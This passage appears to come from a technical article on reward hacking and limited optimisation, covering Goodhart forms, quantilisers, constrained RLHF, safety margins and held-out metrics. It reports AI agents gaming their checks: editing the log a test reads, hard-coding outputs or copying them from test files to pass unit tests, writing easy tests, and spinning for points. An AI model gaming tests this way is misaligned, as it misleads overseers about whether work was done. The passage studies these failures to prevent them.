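Extremes aren't the only problem, though. *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes four forms of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The examples here are invented:

| Form | Example | Does a threshold help? |
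|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The best of ten policies was partly lucky in its test | A little, if the search selects less hard |
| Causal | Fast replies usually go with happy customers, so a policy sends empty replies fast | No, because empty replies pass |
| Extremal | The policy that scores 25 | Yes, if training stops early enough |
| Adversarial | An agent edits the log that the test reads | No, because an edit can meet any threshold |

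According to *Embedded Agency*, the four tend to appear in this order as optimisation gets stronger, so weaker optimisation might prevent the last two. But an agent that can already write to the log may not need much optimisation to find the edit.

### From satisficing to quantilisers

Yu and colleagues base their pass-fail tests on satisficing, an idea from the economist Herbert Simon, whose 1947 work they cite. In his version, a person with limited time and information looks through the options and takes the first one that is good enough. Simon's rule resembles the third row of the first table because, unlike a list of thresholds, it includes a search and a point at which the search ends. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) suggests that satisficing may partly solve the safety problems of strong optimisation.

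One objection to thresholds is that an agent that only needs a good enough result might build another agent that maximises, since a maximiser would very likely deliver one. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design called a quantiliser that may avoid this. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantiliser takes a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a human might take, ranks them by expected utility, and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

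Suppose γ contains 1,000 equally likely policies. In the example above, 999 of them have scores spread evenly from 0 to 10, and one is the exploit that scores 25.

| Choice | Chance of the exploit | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the 1,000 | 0.1% | about 5 |
| Top 10% | 1% | about 9.4 |
| Top 1% | 10% | about 8.5 |
| Highest score | 100% | −5 |

Taylor showed that choosing from the top 10% can multiply the expected cost of relying on γ by at most 10, and choosing from the top 1% by at most 100. The reason is simple. If T is the top share q and c(a) ≥ 0 is the unknown cost of action a, then

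$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantiliser}}[c] = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{a \in T}\gamma(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[c].$$

The designer doesn't have to know which actions are harmful, as long as γ rarely takes them or they do little harm when it does.

A quantiliser also solves a constrained problem, maximising expected utility on the condition that no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under γ. Unlike a threshold on the score, this constraint limits how unusual the behaviour can be. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* explains that, by Taylor's optimality theorem, you can't do better than quantilise if all you know about the true cost is that γ keeps its average within some bound. The commenter adds that sampling N actions and taking the best is almost as good. With N = 10, this picks the exploit about 1% of the time, like the quantiliser.

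The guarantee depends on the trusted distribution γ, and *Embedded Agency* asks where such a distribution would come from. MIRI adds that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games. If an agent quantilises at 10% in each of 20 decisions, a given sequence of actions can be 10²⁰ times as likely as under γ, which makes the bound useless. LessWrong's *Quantilization* page calls the quantiliser more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

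Vamplew and colleagues argued for limited optimisation in 2022, and Roy presents his constrained game characters as an example of its benefits. In his method, the adjustable multipliers limit optimisation by shifting effort away from a goal once the policy has reached its target. Roy also thinks that having to write a detection function and a limit for each behaviour makes designers more thorough, which by itself lowers the risk of exploits.

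*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is less hopeful about limiting optimisation. It expects performance to fall significantly, because the agent would plan and act less well at everything, and so doubts that the added safety would justify the loss. This criticism applies most strongly to quantilisers. It applies less to thresholds, because a client who needs 9,500 requests per second and has no use for more loses nothing when training stops there.

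### Holding a language model at its target

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) tested whether thresholds can stop training at the right point. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward scored how closely the wording matched a reference reply, and the other scored whether the reply had the same purpose, such as asking a question. In place of human ratings, they used an average of other automatic measures of text quality.

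When the team maximised either reward alone, quality rose and then fell. They call the reward score at which quality peaked a proxy point. The rewards also affected each other, so the best pair of scores differed from the two scores found separately. Thresholds based on the best pair worked better than those based on the separate scores.

They then compared several ways of training. "Close to the original" means having a low KL divergence, which measures how far training has moved the model's probabilities from their original values.

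| Aim | Requirement on the two scores | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise a weighted sum, with a limit on KL divergence | none | lower quality than the best two methods |
| Minimise the weighted squared distance from the proxy points | none | lower quality than the best two methods |
| Maximise a weighted sum | each at most its proxy point | scores stayed below the limits, but training was less stable |
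| Stay close to the original | each at least its proxy point | high quality, but one score kept rising past its point |
| Stay close to the original | each exactly at its proxy point | slightly higher quality at the end of training |

The last two rows show the same weakness as "at least 8". A lower limit didn't stop the score for purpose from overshooting, and Moskovitz and colleagues suggest this may explain the slightly worse result. With an exact target, the multiplier can become negative, so training can push a score back down.

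The thresholds had to be accurate. Setting them 10% too high led to worse text, because training pushed the scores past the useful range and ignored closeness to the original. Setting them 10% too low gave faster progress at first but a lower final quality. The team needed ten training runs to find the proxy points, and gave the weighted methods the same number to find good weights. They also tried adjusting the thresholds during a single run, which used much less computing and still gave good results. However, the range of good thresholds was small enough that the starting guesses might already have included one.

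All these methods need some access to the true objective, here the quality measure, to find where the rewards fail. A team that could easily measure quality at every step could train on it directly. Thresholds are useful when a team can make a few reliable measurements but not millions.

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai and colleagues (2023) used a limit for a different purpose. They trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then trained a language model to maximise helpfulness while keeping the average harm score below a limit. Once the average reaches the limit, the language model can't offset more harm with more helpfulness. But the harm score is also learned, and because the limit applies to an average, many harmless answers can offset a very harmful one, as with the spilled drinks.

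Moskovitz and colleagues' method has since become a baseline for newer methods. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies it with a single reward model built on a language model. The team searched for the proxy point several times and used the most conservative result, which amounts to a safety margin.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that stopping early is enough. It adapts small grid puzzles from 2017, in which the agent sees one reward while a hidden score measures safety. Without any training on the puzzles, frontier language models earned high visible rewards but did poorly on the hidden score. Reinforcement learning then raised the visible reward but didn't improve safety, and sometimes made it worse. A threshold on the visible reward might have limited the damage from training, but it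 couldn't have fixed the poor hidden scores the models had before training.

### Requirements nobody wrote down

*Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020) starts from the problem that people care about far too many things to list them all for a robot. Thresholds only partly help with this. Suppose a server has 100 units of processor time and needs 40 to meet its throughput requirement and 35 to meet its response-time requirement. Backups also need processor time, but nobody listed them as a requirement.

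If the learner maximises throughput subject to the response-time limit, it allocates 65 units to throughput and none to backups. If it only has to meet the specification, 25 units are left over, and it might allocate some of them to backups. The specification removes the incentive to take time away from backups, but it gives the learner no reason to run them.

The designer can add a requirement for backups, and then another for whatever goes wrong next. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) compares this to "whack-a-mole", because each fix tends to lead to gaming of something else that nobody was monitoring. Roy compares it to tax rules, where companies keep finding loopholes however complex the rules become. But separate requirements make it easy to add each fix without rebalancing the others. In the server example, requiring 15 units for backups still leaves 10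 to spare.

### Passing the test without doing the work

A policy can meet a stated requirement without doing the intended task. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites language models that passed unit tests by writing trivial or hard-coded solutions instead of general, correct code. For example, a program that always prints 1, 2, 3 will pass a test of whether it can sort the numbers 3, 1 and 2.

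A unit test is already a threshold, because a program either passes or fails and earns no extra reward for passing by a wider margin. Exploiting the test doesn't require pushing any quantity to an extreme, so the argument from the first example doesn't apply.

The same paper mentions an agent in a racing game that collected points by spinning in circles instead of finishing the race. Capping the points at what a clean race would earn might not fix this, because the agent could still reach the cap by spinning.

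Limited optimisation assumes that an exploit takes more optimisation to find than the intended behaviour. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes this as an intuition, and the opposite can be true when a task is hard. For example, writing a program that sorts any list is harder than writing one that prints the three numbers a test expects. A tight threshold makes this worse because it rules out legitimate attempts that are merely decent. If a specification can't be met without an exploit, every policy that passes has used one, so a pass on a requirement that looked impossible is a reason to check the measurement.

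Tests can also reject correct work. Developers have widely used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, to compare language models. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems that models often failed. The Decoder reported that at least 59.4% of them (82 problems, or about 16% of the whole set) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. The rate may be much lower among the other 362 problems, since OpenAI didn't choose the 138 at random.

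A faulty test is worse as a training reward than as a benchmark. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem. Seven are correct but fail because the test requires a detail missing from the task description, and one passes by copying the expected output from the test file. The GRPO formula gives the copied attempt a score of about 2.6 and each correct one about −0.4, so training makes copying more likely and correct solutions less likely.

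Agents that write their own tests can also cheat by making the tests easy to pass. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports that a 2025 method by Farquhar and colleagues avoided this kind of multi-step hacking in language-model agents. The method trains each step only on what happens within a limited time, and uses an overseer's approval to account for later consequences. Writing an easy test then earns the agent no credit for passing it later. The method changes which results count towards the reward, and the pass mark can stay the same.

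### Maximising the chance of passing

A requirement with an upper limit can still give an agent an open-ended goal. Arbital's *Low impact* page uses the story of the Sorcerer's Apprentice, in which enchanted broomsticks keep pouring water into a cauldron that is already full. One explanation is that they want to be as certain as possible that it is full.

Suppose a broomstick is 99% sure that the cauldron is full, and each further bucket halves the remaining doubt. The first extra bucket raises the probability by 0.5 percentage points and the second by 0.25. The gain shrinks but never reaches zero, so an agent that maximises the probability of passing never has a reason to stop. A reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing creates this incentive, and so does Yu and colleagues' goal that every episode must pass every test.

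The designer can subtract a penalty for each bucket. If the penalty is equivalent to 0.1 percentage points, pouring each of the first three buckets increases the total reward, but pouring the fourth doesn't. However, this penalty is another weight that someone has to choose, and it covers only buckets. The agent might still use a lot of something else, such as extra sensors to check the water level.

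Another remedy is to put a threshold on the probability too, as a chance constraint does. If the goal is to be at least 99% sure that the cauldron is full, the agent has already met it and doesn't need to add more water, though, as before, it still may. Arbital's own proposal is a low-impact agent, which tries to fill the cauldron while affecting everything else as little as possible. This gives the agent a reason to stop, provided someone can define and measure the effect.

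### Margins against small shifts

Constrained maximisation creates a different risk because it tends to push policies up to their limits. A policy at its limit has no margin for the differences between training data and new data that Ramirez and colleagues warn about.

Suppose a server's average response time may be at most 100 milliseconds, and training produces a policy that averages exactly 100. After deployment, the average shifts by a normally distributed random amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 milliseconds. The server then has a 50% chance of exceeding its limit. With five independent limits like this one, it has a 97% chance of exceeding at least one.

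The remedy is to train with a stricter limit than the real one:

$$J_C(\pi) \le d - z\sigma,$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the shift and z sets the level of protection. With z = 1.645, the training limit is 96.7 milliseconds and the chance of a breach falls to 5%. Five limits with this margin still give a 23% chance of at least one breach. To bring that down to 5%, each limit needs z of about 2.32, or a training limit of 95.4 milliseconds for this one.

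A margin reduces the reward. If the multiplier is 20 requests per second for each millisecond, a margin of 4.6 milliseconds reduces it by at least 92 requests per second. The designer also has to estimate σ, ideally from measurements of earlier policies before and after deployment. If the shift is in one direction, for example because real traffic is always heavier than simulated traffic, the margin also has to cover the average shift.

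Margins protect against measurement errors and changes in conditions, but not against exploits. A program that copies its answers from the test file can meet a stricter pass mark as easily as the original.

### Two-sided limits, held-out metrics and a capped objective

In the first example, replacing "at least 8" with "between 8 and 12" guarantees a true value of at least 8, whichever passing policy the learner picks. The exact targets of Moskovitz and colleagues work the same way. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes a research project on agents that pursue a given level of a quantity instead of maximising it.

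An upper limit is a poor target for something that keeps getting better as it increases, such as the number of days without an accident, but it can still be useful as an alarm. If the fastest known configuration of a database handles 15,000 requests per second and a new policy appears to handle 40,000, the measurement is probably wrong. The team can investigate the result before accepting it, without training the learner to avoid high throughput.

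The team can also keep some metrics out of training and use them only to check the final policy. For example, a program that always prints 1, 2, 3 fails when given a different list. For language models, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends human judgements that played no part in training, along with adversarial prompts and safety tests. However, a held-out metric loses its value if the team keeps discarding policies that fail it and training new ones, because the metric then becomes part of the search. Held-out tests can also leak into training data, and OpenAI's audit found that leading models had seen some of the SWE-bench Verified problems during training.

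Finally, the designer has to decide what the learner should do once it has met every threshold. An ordinary constrained MDP keeps maximising the main reward, even where that reward is flawed. Capping the reward, as the circuit designers did, removes the incentive to go further but doesn't determine which of the passing policies the learner chooses. Moskovitz and colleagues settled that choice by making closeness to the original model the main objective. If the original policy in the first example scores 5, the closest policy that meets "at least 8" scores exactly 8. A designer who wants a margin can set the threshold at 9, which is still below the point where the measure fails.
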